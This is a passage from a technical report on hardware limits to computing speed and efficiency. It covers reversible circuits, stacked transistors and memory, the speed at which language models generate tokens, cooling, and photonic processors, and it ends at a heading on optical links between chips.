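If the ramp lasts 100 times as long as RC, the loss is 1% of CV² instead of 50%. As the voltage ramps down, the charge flows back into the supply.

Thornton explains why an adiabatic circuit should avoid erasing information even though today's chips operate far above Landauer's minimum. The charge can return to the supply only if the circuit can undo the step that put the charge there. An adiabatic circuit that simply erases a bit therefore loses energy on the scale of CV², about a million times Landauer's minimum of k_B T ln 2.

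Slower ramps save energy only up to a point, because leakage continues for as long as the operation lasts. An operation uses the least energy at the ramp time where leakage and resistance lose equal amounts. At shorter ramp times, doubling the ramp time halves the energy per operation. Since the circuit also does half as many operations per second, its power falls to a quarter.

Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire Computing, a London company developing reversible chips, told FirstPrinciples that AI can make up for slower chips by running more of them in parallel. Two chips at half speed would match the throughput of one at full speed and use half the power, but serial computations would take twice as long. At the H100's price, the second chip would cost $30,000 and save about $1,500 in electricity over five years. Using two slower chips is therefore worthwhile only if chips get much cheaper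 or if power and cooling are the scarcer resource.

Adiabatic circuits have other overheads. Most represent each signal with a complementary pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. They also charge every node in every cycle, whether or not its value changes. If only a tenth of the nodes switch per cycle in a conventional circuit, an adiabatic one has to recover about 90% of its energy to use no more than the conventional one. Thornton expects the technique to suit highly repetitive tasks, such as calculating checksums, rather than general-purpose processors.

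DeBenedictis counts about a dozen research programmes that have built adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a product. DeBenedictis mainly blames the power supply, in which energy swings back and forth between the chip and an inductor, a coil or wire that briefly stores it. The inductor must handle about as much power as an equivalent conventional chip would use, so even small losses matter. Superconducting inductors could help. DeBenedictis calculates that one layer of them would be enough for Horse Ridge, a small chip that controls quantum computers at 4 kelvin, but NVIDIA's B200 AI chip would need hundreds.

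Vaire tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a scientist at the company, says it is the first chip with reversible logic and an energy-recycling power supply on the same piece of silicon. eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* describes its logic as deliberately simple, consisting of adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a row of storage cells.

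A 30% saving means about 1.4 times as many operations per joule, an improvement that conventional AI chips make in about a year at Epoch AI's rate. Simulations suggest that larger savings are possible. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) calculated that one adiabatic design could reduce switching energy about tenfold. But a simulated circuit is far from a commercial processor, and in April 2026 Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described Vaire's silicon as a proof of concept. Reversible computing offers a way past the CMOS limit, but nobody has yet shown that it can beat an ordinary chip at a useful task once all its overheads are counted.

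### The quantum limit

Quantum mechanics limits the speed of even a computer that wastes no energy. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that a system takes at least h/(4E) to change into a state completely distinguishable from its current one, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. The maximum rate is therefore 4E/h, or about 6 × 10³³ changes per second for each joule. The system must have this energy but need not turn any of it into heat.

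Seth Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). If its entire mass were available as energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the computer could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. LineShine performs 2.2 × 10¹⁸ and weighs far more than a kilogram. Even if supercomputers kept improving as fast as they did between Roadrunner and LineShine, they would take about 175 years to reach Lloyd's figure. Lloyd compared his computer's memory to a thermonuclear explosion, and if the computer occupied one litre, its temperature would be about 600 million degrees.

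A single transistor is equally far from the quantum limit. A switch with an energy of 10⁻¹⁸ joules, the top of Ho and colleagues' range, could in principle change state 6 × 10¹⁵ times a second, about a million times the clock frequency of Intel's 6.2 GHz processor. Heat and wire delays keep real chips far below this rate.

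## Stacking transistors, chips and memory in three dimensions

An ordinary chip has one layer of transistors, with many layers of wiring above it. Building upwards could fit more transistors in the same area and bring circuits closer to each other and to their memory, but the heat would still have to leave through the same outer surfaces. Engineers can stack individual transistors, as in a CFET, where one transistor of a complementary pair sits on top of the other. They can also build or bond whole layers of circuits on top of each other, or stack memory chips and put the stack beside a processor or, experimentally, on top of it.

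### One transistor on top of another

Stacking n-type and p-type transistors removes the gap between them and lets both use the same area. An early Intel version halved the area of a simple circuit, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel’s Stacked Nanosheet Transistors Could Be the Next Step in Moore’s Law*.

The saving can be smaller in practice, because wires need room to get past one transistor to the other. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) compares three IBM designs by area, measured as gate pitch times cell height. The area is 6,045 square nanometres in IBM's 2 nm process and 3,953 with one transistor directly above the other, a saving of 35%. IBM's new design staggers the two transistors so that wires can reach each one directly, which reduces the area to 2,958, a saving of 51%. This doubles the density, but it is a one-time gain, and imec's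 roadmap already includes stacking in its later generations.

Manufacturers can make a CFET in two ways. In the monolithic method, they grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cut them into tall, narrow structures and make both transistors in one sequence of steps. The hard part is adding and removing materials deep inside those structures. In the sequential method, they make the lower transistors first, bond a thin layer of silicon on top and build the upper transistors in it. The individual steps are simpler, and each layer can have the crystal orientation that suits its type of transistor. But this method requires flipping the wafer twice, and imec warns that flipping distorts the wafer and makes the layers harder to align.

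Heat from the steps that form the upper transistor can also damage the lower one. IBM found that a conventional process raised the threshold voltage from 0.35 to 0.55 volts and increased gate leakage about a hundredfold. More Than Moore reports that a different gate process largely solved this. The bonding layer in IBM's sequential design is less than 30 nanometres thick, and each 10 nanometres of thickness adds 2.5% to a cell's capacitance, and so to its switching energy.

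imec thinks the monolithic method will reach production sooner. By 2038, its roadmap includes sequential CFETs too, according to Tom's Hardware. IBM worked on the monolithic method for more than three years before choosing the sequential one, partly because it could allow more than two layers.

The test devices have quickly reached realistic sizes. In 2023, Intel announced CFETs with a gate pitch of 60 nanometres (Intel, 2023), and TSMC presented some at 48. In June 2026, Samsung demonstrated a pitch of 42 nanometres (Wang, 2026, *Samsung pushes vertical transistor design as chip scaling hits limits*), the pitch imec expects chips to need in the 2030s. Each of Samsung's transistors had three silicon sheets, the most so far in a CFET, according to the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026). At the same conference, Intel presented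 inverters at 45 nanometres that worked at supply voltages from 0.3 to 1 volt.

Circuits are at an earlier stage. TSMC presented a 101-stage ring oscillator, which is a loop of inverters that switch one after another. It also presented a six-transistor memory cell that IEDM's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025) called the world's smallest. Wong and colleagues wrote that TSMC had got much further than anyone expected, but 101 inverters contain only 202 transistors, and a large chip has around 100 billion.

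IBM expects its design to reach the market in about five years, around 2031. Lapedus's *Imec, TSMC, Samsung-IBM Make Progress With CFETs* reported that imec was also aiming for 2031 for CFETs, but imec has since moved its date to 2033. SemiWiki quotes an IBM engineer's rule of thumb that an idea takes ten years to get from a paper at IEDM, the main conference on electronic devices, to high-volume production. By that rule, the design in TSMC's 2023 paper would also reach high-volume production in 2033.

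CFETs may not make circuits faster. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes simulations of a 15-stage ring oscillator in which the first CFET generation, A7, matched the speed of N2 only after changes to reduce its capacitance. Smaller cells have narrower channels, which carry less current. The next two generations would need further changes just to maintain that speed without producing too much heat per unit area.

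IBM is more optimistic and promises 50% more performance than its 2 nm process at the same power. Its staggered layout allows wider channels, but More Than Moore points out that IBM's performance graph is based on single transistors rather than cells or whole chips. IBM's earlier claims are another reason for some caution. In 2021 it promised about 333 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2 nm process, while TSMC's N2 has about 236 million.

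### Layers of logic

Manufacturers can also make two chips separately and bond them face to face or face to back. The spacing of the connections matters most. Conventional solder bumps are about 50 micrometres apart, which allows 400 connections per square millimetre. In hybrid bonding, copper pads on one chip fuse directly with pads on the other, which allows about 12,000 connections per square millimetre at a pitch of 9 micrometres and a million at 1 micrometre.

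Stacking also shortens wires. If a designer divides a square chip into n layers of equal area, each side shrinks by a factor of √n. Two layers make the longest wires about 29% shorter, and four layers halve them, so signals that cross the chip arrive sooner. The transistors don't switch faster, and the short wires within a cell stay the same length, so the effect on serial speed is modest.

Bonding chips also doesn't make transistors cheaper. More Than Moore criticises Huawei for counting bonded layers as an increase in transistor density, since anyone could raise that number by adding another chip. A stack of five chips still needs five chips' worth of processed silicon, and bonding them adds to the cost. Solomonoff's feedback loop depends on computing per dollar, so bonding helps it only by making the transistors more useful.

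Stacking can let each layer use the manufacturing process that suits it best. On-chip memory, for instance, gains little from the newest process and could go on a cheaper layer. imec calls this approach CMOS 2.0, and Semiconductor Engineering's *CMOS 2.0* describes it as a stack of specialised layers with very dense connections between them.

The alternative to bonding is to build each layer directly on the one below. Making ordinary silicon transistors requires temperatures that would ruin the wiring underneath, so researchers use materials they can process at lower temperatures. In December 2025, a team from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT presented a chip with carbon-nanotube transistors and a layer of memory above ordinary silicon logic. SkyWater, a US contract manufacturer, made it in a commercial factory. In tests, the chip performed about four times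 as well as a comparable flat chip. In simulations, versions with more layers performed up to twelve times as well on AI tasks.

The comparison was with a flat chip made with similarly old technology, so it doesn't show that the prototype could compete with a current AI chip. The gain came mainly from moving data between memory and logic over many short connections, rather than from faster switching.

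### The gap between processors and memory

Main memory consists of DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. Manufacturers make DRAM with a different process from logic, so it normally sits on separate chips. The connection between memory and processor has improved more slowly than processors have. NVIDIA's P100 chip of 2016 performed 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second and could read 0.73 terabytes per second from memory. The H100 of 2022 was about 47 times as fast at arithmetic but could read from memory only 4.6 times as fast.

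High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows this gap. It is a stack of DRAM chips on top of a control chip, joined by through-silicon vias, which are vertical wires through the silicon. The stack usually sits right next to the processor on a shared base that contains thousands of fine wires. Bandwidth is the number of data wires times the bit rate of each. The H100 has 5,120 data wires running at about 5.2 billion bits per second each, which gives 3.35 terabytes per second. An ordinary memory module has only 64 data wires.

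NVIDIA's Rubin has 16,384 memory wires, each about twice as fast as the H100's, which together carry 22 terabytes per second. Its 16-bit arithmetic is only about four times as fast as the H100's, so at that precision memory has started to catch up with arithmetic. At 4 bits, however, Rubin has to use each number it reads about 800 times to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with about 590 times for the H100 at 16 bits.

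HBM increases bandwidth but does little to reduce latency, because its DRAM cells work much as they do in ordinary memory. A program gains almost nothing from the thousands of extra wires if each read depends on the result of the previous one.

Denser stacking could increase bandwidth further. According to ALLPCB, an electronics website, researchers have tested 12-layer stacks that use hybrid bonding instead of solder. At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, a team from SAIMEMORY, Intel and other companies presented a stack of eight DRAM layers above a logic layer, each with only about 3 micrometres of silicon. The stack transfers about 0.25 terabits per second per square millimetre. At that rate, a stack covering a chip the size of the H100 would transfer about 25 terabytes per second, more than seven times the H100's current memory bandwidth.

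### How fast a language model writes

A language model writes each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the processor has to read the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. A large model has too many weights to fit in the processor's own memory.

Suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of weights, uses all of them for every token and runs on a chip with a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. Reading the weights takes 100/8,000 of a second, or 12.5 milliseconds, so one user can get at most 80 tokens per second. If each weight takes one byte, the model has 100 billion weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, which makes 200 billion operations per token. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second does these in 0.2 milliseconds. Doubling its clock frequency would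 save 0.1 milliseconds per token, less than 1%, while doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the speed.

The chip can also apply each weight it reads to many users' texts. With 64 users, the total rises to as much as 5,120 tokens per second, but each user still gets at most 80.

Several methods can raise the limit of 80. Rubin's memory would raise it to 220. Dividing the weights among eight chips that read at the same time would raise it eightfold if the chips spent no time exchanging results. Many models use only some of their weights for each token. A small model can also guess the next several tokens, and the large model can then check them all in one pass through its weights.

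In 2026, most large models generate roughly 50 to a few hundred tokens per second for each user, and specialised systems are much faster. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that generates more than 1,000 tokens per second on chips from Cerebras. The same month, the start-up Taalas announced a chip with the weights of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. Taalas reported about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, but the chip can't switch to a different model.

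Cerebras avoids the memory gap without stacking by making a single chip out of a whole wafer. The chip has 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its processing cores, with a total bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second. Three such wafers could hold the model in the example and, if bandwidth were the only limit, generate about 200,000 tokens per second. Real systems of this kind are far slower, so the main bottleneck must be something else, probably the delays between one calculation and the next.

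*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online essay from early 2024, estimates that NVIDIA's A100, which runs at 1.41 GHz, takes about 30 clock ticks to read from its nearest cache and 200 to 350 to read from the next one. It estimates that even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 ticks, and that one that uses the chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds. A typical model needs about 200 multiplications in a row for each token. At 100 microseconds each, they take 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to 50 tokens per second. The limit would rise to about 1,100 tokens per second if each took 4.5 microseconds, but most of the chip would be idle.

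Clock frequency is a poor measure of how fast an AI thinks. A graphics processor ticks more than a billion times a second, while neurons fire up to about 100 times a second. This ten-million-fold ratio doesn't show how much faster an AI thinks than a person, because an A100 generating 50 tokens per second takes 28 million ticks to produce each token. Tokens per second is a better measure, though still imperfect, since a model may need thousands of tokens for something a person sees at once.

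The essay recommends comparing AIs by throughput instead. That makes sense for estimating how much thinking a data centre can do in total, but Yudkowsky's speed explosion needs each researcher to think faster, which is measured by tokens per second in a single chain. Gwern, a writer on AI, similarly argues that the fastest demonstrations are a better guide than ordinary chatbots to how fast a human-level AI could be.

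A commenter on the essay who works on AI chips thought that current manufacturing might make a model about a million times as fast as the brain if every weight had its own multiplier. A model with 175 billion weights would then need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The commenter didn't expect anyone to build such hardware, because slower hardware that many users share is worth more per dollar. The essay's author called the proposal speculative and noted that signals would take much longer to cross that much silicon. Both objections seem right for now, although Taalas's chip suggests that some buyers may pay for speed when the model is small.

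### Getting the heat out

If n equally active layers are stacked, n times as much power has to leave through the same surface. If a cooling system keeps a single layer 50 °C hotter than the coolant, the difference would be about 100 °C with two layers and about 200 °C with four, far more than a chip can tolerate. Silicon conducts heat well, but the insulation around the wires in each layer slows its escape. At the H100's power density, 10 micrometres of glass-like insulation adds about 6 °C, and heat from the bottom of a tall stack may have to cross many such layers.

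In December 2025, imec published simulations of a graphics processor with four stacks of memory on top of it, each 12 chips high. The processor's peak temperature was over 140 °C, compared with 69 °C when the memory sat beside it with the same cooling. The memory, DRAM, is particularly sensitive to heat because its capacitors lose charge faster when hot. imec got the peak down to about 71 °C by removing the control chips from the memory stacks, adding silicon to spread the heat, cooling both sides and halving the processor's clock frequency. Halving the frequency slowed AI training by 28%, but imec still expected the stacked design to do more computing for its size.

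Better cooling could reduce the need for such compromises. In 2025, Microsoft found in tests that liquid flowing through tiny channels etched into the back of a chip removed heat up to three times as well as a conventional cold plate. Future stacks could also have channels between the layers, though these would take up space needed for the vertical wires. For CFETs, imec suggests electrically insulating the lower transistor with a material that conducts heat well.

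Chips can also manage heat as they run. At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, Intel presented a stacked AI processor with temperature sensors less than 216 micrometres apart. Using the sensors' readings to slow cores individually reduced the time a task took by 24%, presumably because the cooler cores no longer had to slow down along with the hottest ones. The improvement came from better control of the stacked chip, so it doesn't show that the chip was faster than a flat one.

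AMD already sells processors with an extra layer of cache. The first desktop model, the Ryzen 7 5800X3D of 2022, had a peak frequency of 4.5 GHz, compared with 4.7 GHz for the version without the extra layer. It still ran many games faster because it waited for main memory less often. In 2024, AMD moved the cache underneath the cores, which put the cores closer to the cooler and allowed higher frequencies. Stacking can improve serial speed a little if a program spends much of its time waiting for data that fits in the larger cache.

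Logic that is busy all the time is harder to stack. If total power can't rise, each of n layers gets 1/n of it. In the most favourable case, voltage falls in proportion to frequency, so each layer can run at 1/n^(1/3) of the original frequency and total throughput rises by a factor of n^(2/3). Eight layers would then have four times the throughput at half the clock frequency. But supply voltages are already close to the lowest practical level. If the voltage can't fall at all, eight layers would have to run at an eighth of the frequency, and total throughput wouldn't increase.

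Memory is easier to stack because only a small part of it is active at any moment. The most dependable benefits of stacking are therefore more transistors per unit area and more bandwidth between processors and memory. The extra bandwidth can make a language model's sequential steps faster until the delays between them become the bottleneck, but most other chains of dependent calculations would gain much less.

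## Computing with light

Heat limits how many layers of active logic engineers can stack. Light can carry signals and do some arithmetic while producing very little heat. A photonic processor is a chip that does part of its arithmetic with light.

McMahon (2023) argues in *The physics of optical computing* that the speed of light is not why such a chip might be fast. Electrical signals already cross an ordinary chip at about 20% of the speed of light in a vacuum, and careful wire design can raise this to 50%. Light in a silicon waveguide, a narrow strip that guides it across a chip, travels at about 40% of its speed in a vacuum.

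Light does have an advantage over longer distances, because its delay grows only in proportion to the waveguide's length, without the repeaters a long wire needs. According to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), light crosses a centimetre-sized chip in less than 0.1 nanoseconds, and the delay hardly depends on how many receivers the signal reaches.

### Bandwidth, parallel beams and low loss

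McMahon lists eleven features of light that a computer could exploit and expects three to matter most. The first is bandwidth, which here means the range of frequencies available to a signal. This range limits how quickly the signal can change. Light offers about 500 terahertz, 100,000 times the roughly 5 gigahertz of electronic processors.

That ratio overstates the likely gain. A single transistor can switch in about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), so light's advantage over an individual transistor is closer to 1,000-fold. Chips run far slower than their transistors can switch, largely because of heat. A photonic processor also has to get its data from electronics through converters, and McMahon gives 10 gigahertz as an example of how fast they might supply it. That is only about five times the H100's clock frequency, and most of the 500 terahertz would go unused.

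The second feature is parallelism, as each colour or beam can carry a separate number. Beams of different colours can share a waveguide without disturbing each other, and beams in open space can cross, unlike electrical wires.

The third is low loss. An ordinary chip charges and discharges wires for every multiplication, whereas light can pass through glass almost undiminished and perform a calculation as it does. A single lens performs a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into repeating patterns. Even white paint multiplies incoming light by a matrix of random numbers with more than a million rows and columns. Because light waves interfere reversibly, an optical multiplication could in theory use less energy than Landauer's principle requires of a conventional digital multiplier.

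McMahon thinks a successful design will have to combine several of these features. Electronic chips make up for their lower bandwidth with around 100 billion transistors each, so a single fast beam of light can't outperform them.

### How light multiplies a matrix by a vector

Most photonic processors multiply a matrix (a table of numbers) by a vector (a list of numbers). Each number in the result comes from multiplying one row of the matrix by the vector, item by item, and adding up the products. This operation makes up most of the arithmetic in AI systems.

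*Integrated photonic computing* (Qin, Pong and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do it on a chip. One uses microrings, which are tiny loops of waveguide. Each number in the vector gets its own colour of light, and a modulator sets the brightness of that colour in proportion to the number. All the colours travel along one waveguide past a row of rings. Each ring responds to a single colour and diverts a fraction d of it into a second waveguide, leaving 1 − d in the first. A photodetector at the end of each waveguide turns all the light that reaches it into an electric current, which adds the colours together. Subtracting the first waveguide's current from the second's gives each colour a weight of d − (1 − d), or 2d − 1, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

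Suppose the vector is (0.8, 0.5) and the row of the matrix is (0.5, −0.6). The rings divert 75% of the first colour and 20% of the second. The second waveguide then carries 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 units of light, and the first carries 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The difference is 0.1, which matches the correct answer, 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6. Each additional row of the matrix needs its own set of rings and a copy of the light, and all the sets can work at once.

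A second method uses Mach–Zehnder interferometers, which split a beam in two, delay one half and recombine the halves. All the light leaves through one output when there is no delay, and through the other when the delay is half a wavelength. Delays in between divide the light between the outputs, and this division acts as the weight. Engineers set the delay by heating the waveguide or applying a voltage. A mesh of these devices can multiply a vector by a whole matrix, but the number of devices grows with the square of the vector's length.

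### The two processors of April 2025

In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on two photonic processors that were much larger and more complete than most earlier ones. One, built by the California company Lightmatter, has four photonic cores that each multiply by a 128-by-128 matrix, with conventional control chips stacked on top. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the processor has 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components in total.

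The processor ran standard neural networks without modification, including the image classifier ResNet, the text-processing model BERT, and a program that plays Atari games. On one image test, ResNet kept 97.8% of the accuracy it has with 32-bit arithmetic. These networks date from the 2010s and are small by 2026 standards, but earlier photonic chips had run only simplified tasks.

Accuracy was hard to achieve because analog signals cover a limited range. Lightmatter divided each block of numbers by its largest number. A block of 800, 40, −120 and 3 becomes 1, 0.05, −0.15 and 0.00375, and the chip multiplies the result by 800 at the end. With steps of 1/128, though, the last number would round to zero. Lightmatter also amplified the analog results before converting them to digital form, which preserved small differences but risked cutting off the largest values.

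Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that the processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power. That is 0.84 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100.

The comparison depends on what counts as an operation. NVIDIA counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Lightmatter's four cores contain 65,536 multipliers, so 65.5 trillion operations per second is a billion per multiplier. If Lightmatter counts the way NVIDIA does, each multiplier does 500 million multiply-adds per second. If it counts each multiply-add as one operation, each multiplier does a billion, and the figure comparable to NVIDIA's would be 1.7 trillion operations per joule, slightly better than the H100's. Either way, each multiplier works at a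 lower rate than the H100's clock, and the H100 has 8 to 15 times the throughput.

Lightmatter's control chips are made with an older 12-nanometre process, so newer electronics should improve its processor's efficiency. However, its 16-bit format shares one scale factor among many numbers and is less precise than the H100's. The two processors are probably in the same range for energy use, but the results don't show an advantage for light.

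Lightelligence built the other processor, called PACE, around a 64-by-64 array. It solves problems such as max-cut, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Physicists study an equivalent problem in the Ising model. PACE gives each point a value, light for one group and dark for the other. The array multiplies the 64 values by a matrix describing the network, and electronic circuits compare each result with a threshold to produce new values. These pass through the array again, and the process repeats until the values settle. A controlled amount of noise helps PACE search for better solutions.

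Dumé reports that PACE can solve an Ising problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best systems based on graphics processors. Liu, Hua and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026) that each cycle takes 3 nanoseconds. Five nanoseconds would allow only one or two cycles, so a hard problem probably takes longer.

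By this comparison, the graphics processor needs about 2.5 microseconds, which is close to the 4.5 microseconds estimated in an essay on AI speeds for even the smallest matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's A100. A single PACE cycle involves only 4,096 multiplications, so the graphics processor probably spends nearly all its time on overheads rather than arithmetic. PACE's lead is likely to shrink on larger problems, but it does increase serial speed for a chain of small, dependent matrix multiplications. Most of PACE's 3 nanoseconds must go to the electronics, since light crosses the chip in a fraction of a nanosecond.

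A language model performs about 200 successive matrix multiplications to produce each token. At 3 nanoseconds each, they would take 0.6 microseconds, allowing more than a million tokens per second. But the matrices in a large model are thousands of numbers wide, and a 4,096-wide matrix would fill 4,096 arrays of PACE's size. McMahon estimates that a flat photonic chip can hold about a million components per square centimetre. With one component per weight, a model with 100 billion weights would need 10 square metres of chip.

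### The cost of conversion

If a photonic processor receives its data from electronics and returns its results to electronics, it has to convert every number twice. For a vector of N numbers and an N-by-N matrix, that means 2N conversions for N² multiplications. If each conversion takes energy e, the energy per multiplication is

2N × e / N² = 2e / N

Each conversion therefore serves more multiplications when the matrix is larger. It serves 32 in PACE and 64 in one of Lightmatter's cores. McMahon estimates that photonic processors would need N above 10,000 to beat electronic ones at multiplying matrices by vectors. At that size, each conversion would serve more than 5,000 multiplications.

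Nobody has built a programmable processor of that size that is also fast. One of McMahon's own experiments performed more than 500,000 multiplications in each pass of light, but its slow inputs and outputs made it far slower than an electronic chip. Lightelligence has since released PACE 2, which has a 128-by-128 matrix and more than 40,000 photonic components, according to the firm's *Company profile*. Dumé reports that Lightmatter's design could grow to 512 by 512 on one chip. Other working systems are much smaller. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a photonic chip connected to standard AI software in an ordinary server rack, but the chip has only nine inputs and three outputs.

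McMahon thinks the best near-term prospect is a machine that sends light through open space rather than along a flat chip, multiplying a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix by a new vector every nanosecond. It would perform 10¹⁷ multiplications per second, about 200 times the H100's throughput with each multiply-add counted as two operations. It would also need 10¹³ new input numbers per second, which at one byte each is 10 terabytes per second, three times what the H100's memory can deliver. Unless the machine could reuse its inputs, the gap between processor and memory speed would be even wider than in electronic chips.

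Setting up the matrix also requires converting N² numbers. This matters little if the same matrix is used for thousands of vectors. But attention, the mechanism many language models use to relate each token to earlier ones, multiplies numbers that the model has only just calculated. Zhu and colleagues explain that interferometer meshes usually adjust too slowly for this. Newer designs use fast modulators for both sets of numbers, but they must convert both.

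Zhu and colleagues call the energy for converters, memory and lasers a "system tax" and attribute much of the huge spread in published efficiency figures to inconsistent accounting. Qin and colleagues cite 160 trillion operations per joule for Taichi, a system of photonic chips that compute by diffraction. That is more than 100 times the H100's efficiency. *LightIN*, which describes a programmable chip for 4-by-4 matrices, gives 1.875 picojoules per multiply-add, or about 1.1 trillion operations per joule, which is slightly worse than the H100.

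Conversion matters less if the data starts out as light. McMahon expects photonic processors to outperform electronic ones first in tasks such as analysing a camera's view, where optics could reduce an image to a few important features before any electronics is involved. The same goes for processing signals that arrive by optical fibre.

### Precision, memory and switches

In the model that Zhu and colleagues use, each extra bit of precision doubles the power a converter consumes. Going from 8 bits to 16 therefore takes 256 times as much power, whereas the energy a digital multiplier uses grows roughly fourfold. McMahon considers more than 10 bits difficult for any analog computer. PACE averages 7.61 bits and the *LightIN* chip 6.22. Neural networks can often tolerate such low precision, and developers can train them to cope with noise, but many scientific simulations use 64-bit numbers.

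AI's move towards 4-bit arithmetic should help photonic processors, as Lightmatter points out, but it also helps their electronic competitors. NVIDIA's Rubin is roughly ten times as efficient at 4 bits as the H100 is at 16, so photonic processors now have to compete with considerably more efficient electronics than when Lightmatter's chip came out. Martin Stein, a researcher in McMahon's group, says in Oaks-Leaf (2026), *Making light work of matrix multiplication*, that optics researchers struggle to keep up with the people improving existing hardware.

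Light is also hard to store. A metre of optical fibre delays it by about 5 nanoseconds, so at 10 billion pulses per second the fibre holds 50 bits. Processors therefore keep their data in electronic memory. Some materials can hold the weights of a matrix without power by switching between two solid structures that absorb different amounts of light. Liu and colleagues note that these materials still switch slowly and wear out.

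One light beam barely affects another, which lets beams cross but also makes optical switches weak. A neural network needs more than matrix multiplications, because two in a row are equivalent to a single multiplication by a different matrix. Between them, the network applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Most photonic processors convert the signal to electricity for this step and then back to light, which takes energy and adds delay at every layer.

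Researchers have made some progress on doing this step optically. In *Scalable Integrated Photonic Computing* (2026), Xue, Xu and colleagues presented a silicon-nitride device that combines weighting with a nonlinear function. McMahon cites laboratory switches that respond to pulses lasting 46 femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond), but nobody has yet worked out how to manufacture such devices reliably in large numbers. General-purpose digital logic would need billions of good optical transistors, so nearly all current work aims at specialised analog processors.

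### The size of optical components

Wavelength limits how small optical components can be. By McMahon's estimate, they are about 10,000 times less dense on flat chips than transistors are.

Zhu and colleagues object that component density is a poor guide to throughput, and a comparison of actual chips supports them. Lightmatter's cores contain about 4,700 multipliers per square centimetre. The H100 completes about 34,000 16-bit multiply-adds per square centimetre in each clock tick. That is only seven times as many, because each multiply-add takes many transistors. The comparison somewhat favours Lightmatter because it leaves out the area of the control chips.

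Using several colours at once could narrow the gap. In *Spatial‐Wavelength Multiplexing Error‐Controlled Photonic Analog Computing System*, one microring processed five signals simultaneously, using no more power than it did for one. In theory it could handle 109. But each signal still needs its own modulator and detector, so the saving applies only to the part between them.

Optical components can also shrink. In *Approaching physical limits of latent dimensionality in optical computing*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) estimate that photonic processors typically take up about 100 times the area of comparable analog electronic ones. They derived a limit on how densely light can process information, and built a device of 20.6 by 44.8 micrometres that comes close to it. The device recognised handwritten digits with 92.9% accuracy, but it can't be reprogrammed for another task because a pattern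 etched into the silicon determines the calculation. To make it reprogrammable, they suggest adding materials with adjustable optical properties.

### Q.ANT's commercial processors

Q.ANT, a company in Stuttgart, already sells photonic processors. Its first product came out in November 2024, and the company claimed it was 30 times as energy-efficient as conventional chips, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Q.ANT Launches Photonic Processor*. A year later, Q.ANT (2025) announced the NPU 2, which also uses light to compute nonlinear functions. Q.ANT planned to ship the first servers in the first half of 2026.

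In June 2026, the company ran an image generator and a forecasting model on the NPU 2. The announcement, Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*, describes the 30-fold gain as a target for matrix operations in the photonic circuit. The figure does not cover a whole server, where the converters and memory could use up much of the saving. The company also reported its first commercial orders, through the cloud provider IONOS, and said that supercomputing centres in Munich and Jülich were using its hardware.

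The latest version, the NPU Gen 2+, appeared on 17 November 2026 and adds Fourier transforms. According to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, Q.ANT paired it with an AMD graphics processor to run a language model, using optical Fourier transforms in place of an attention layer. The announcement gives no measurements of speed or energy use. Commercial systems are due in the second half of 2027.

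Fourier transforms suit light because the matrix never changes, but electronic computers can also do them with a fast algorithm. Transforming 1,024 numbers takes about a million multiplications with the full matrix and roughly 10,000 steps with the standard fast algorithm. An optical processor needs 2,048 conversions, so each one replaces only about five steps of the fast algorithm, compared with 512 multiplications for the full matrix. The optical processor would save energy only if the conversions used very little energy.

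According to Jon Peddie Research's *Remember optical computing*, the NPU works alongside conventional processors rather than replacing them. Q.ANT's chief executive, Michael Förtsch, acknowledged there that the return on investment for running language models remained elusive. Opinions on the timetable differ, but Zaijun Chen, who co-founded the photonic start-up Opticore, told Oaks-Leaf that large-scale applications would come within five to ten years.

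### Optical links between chips

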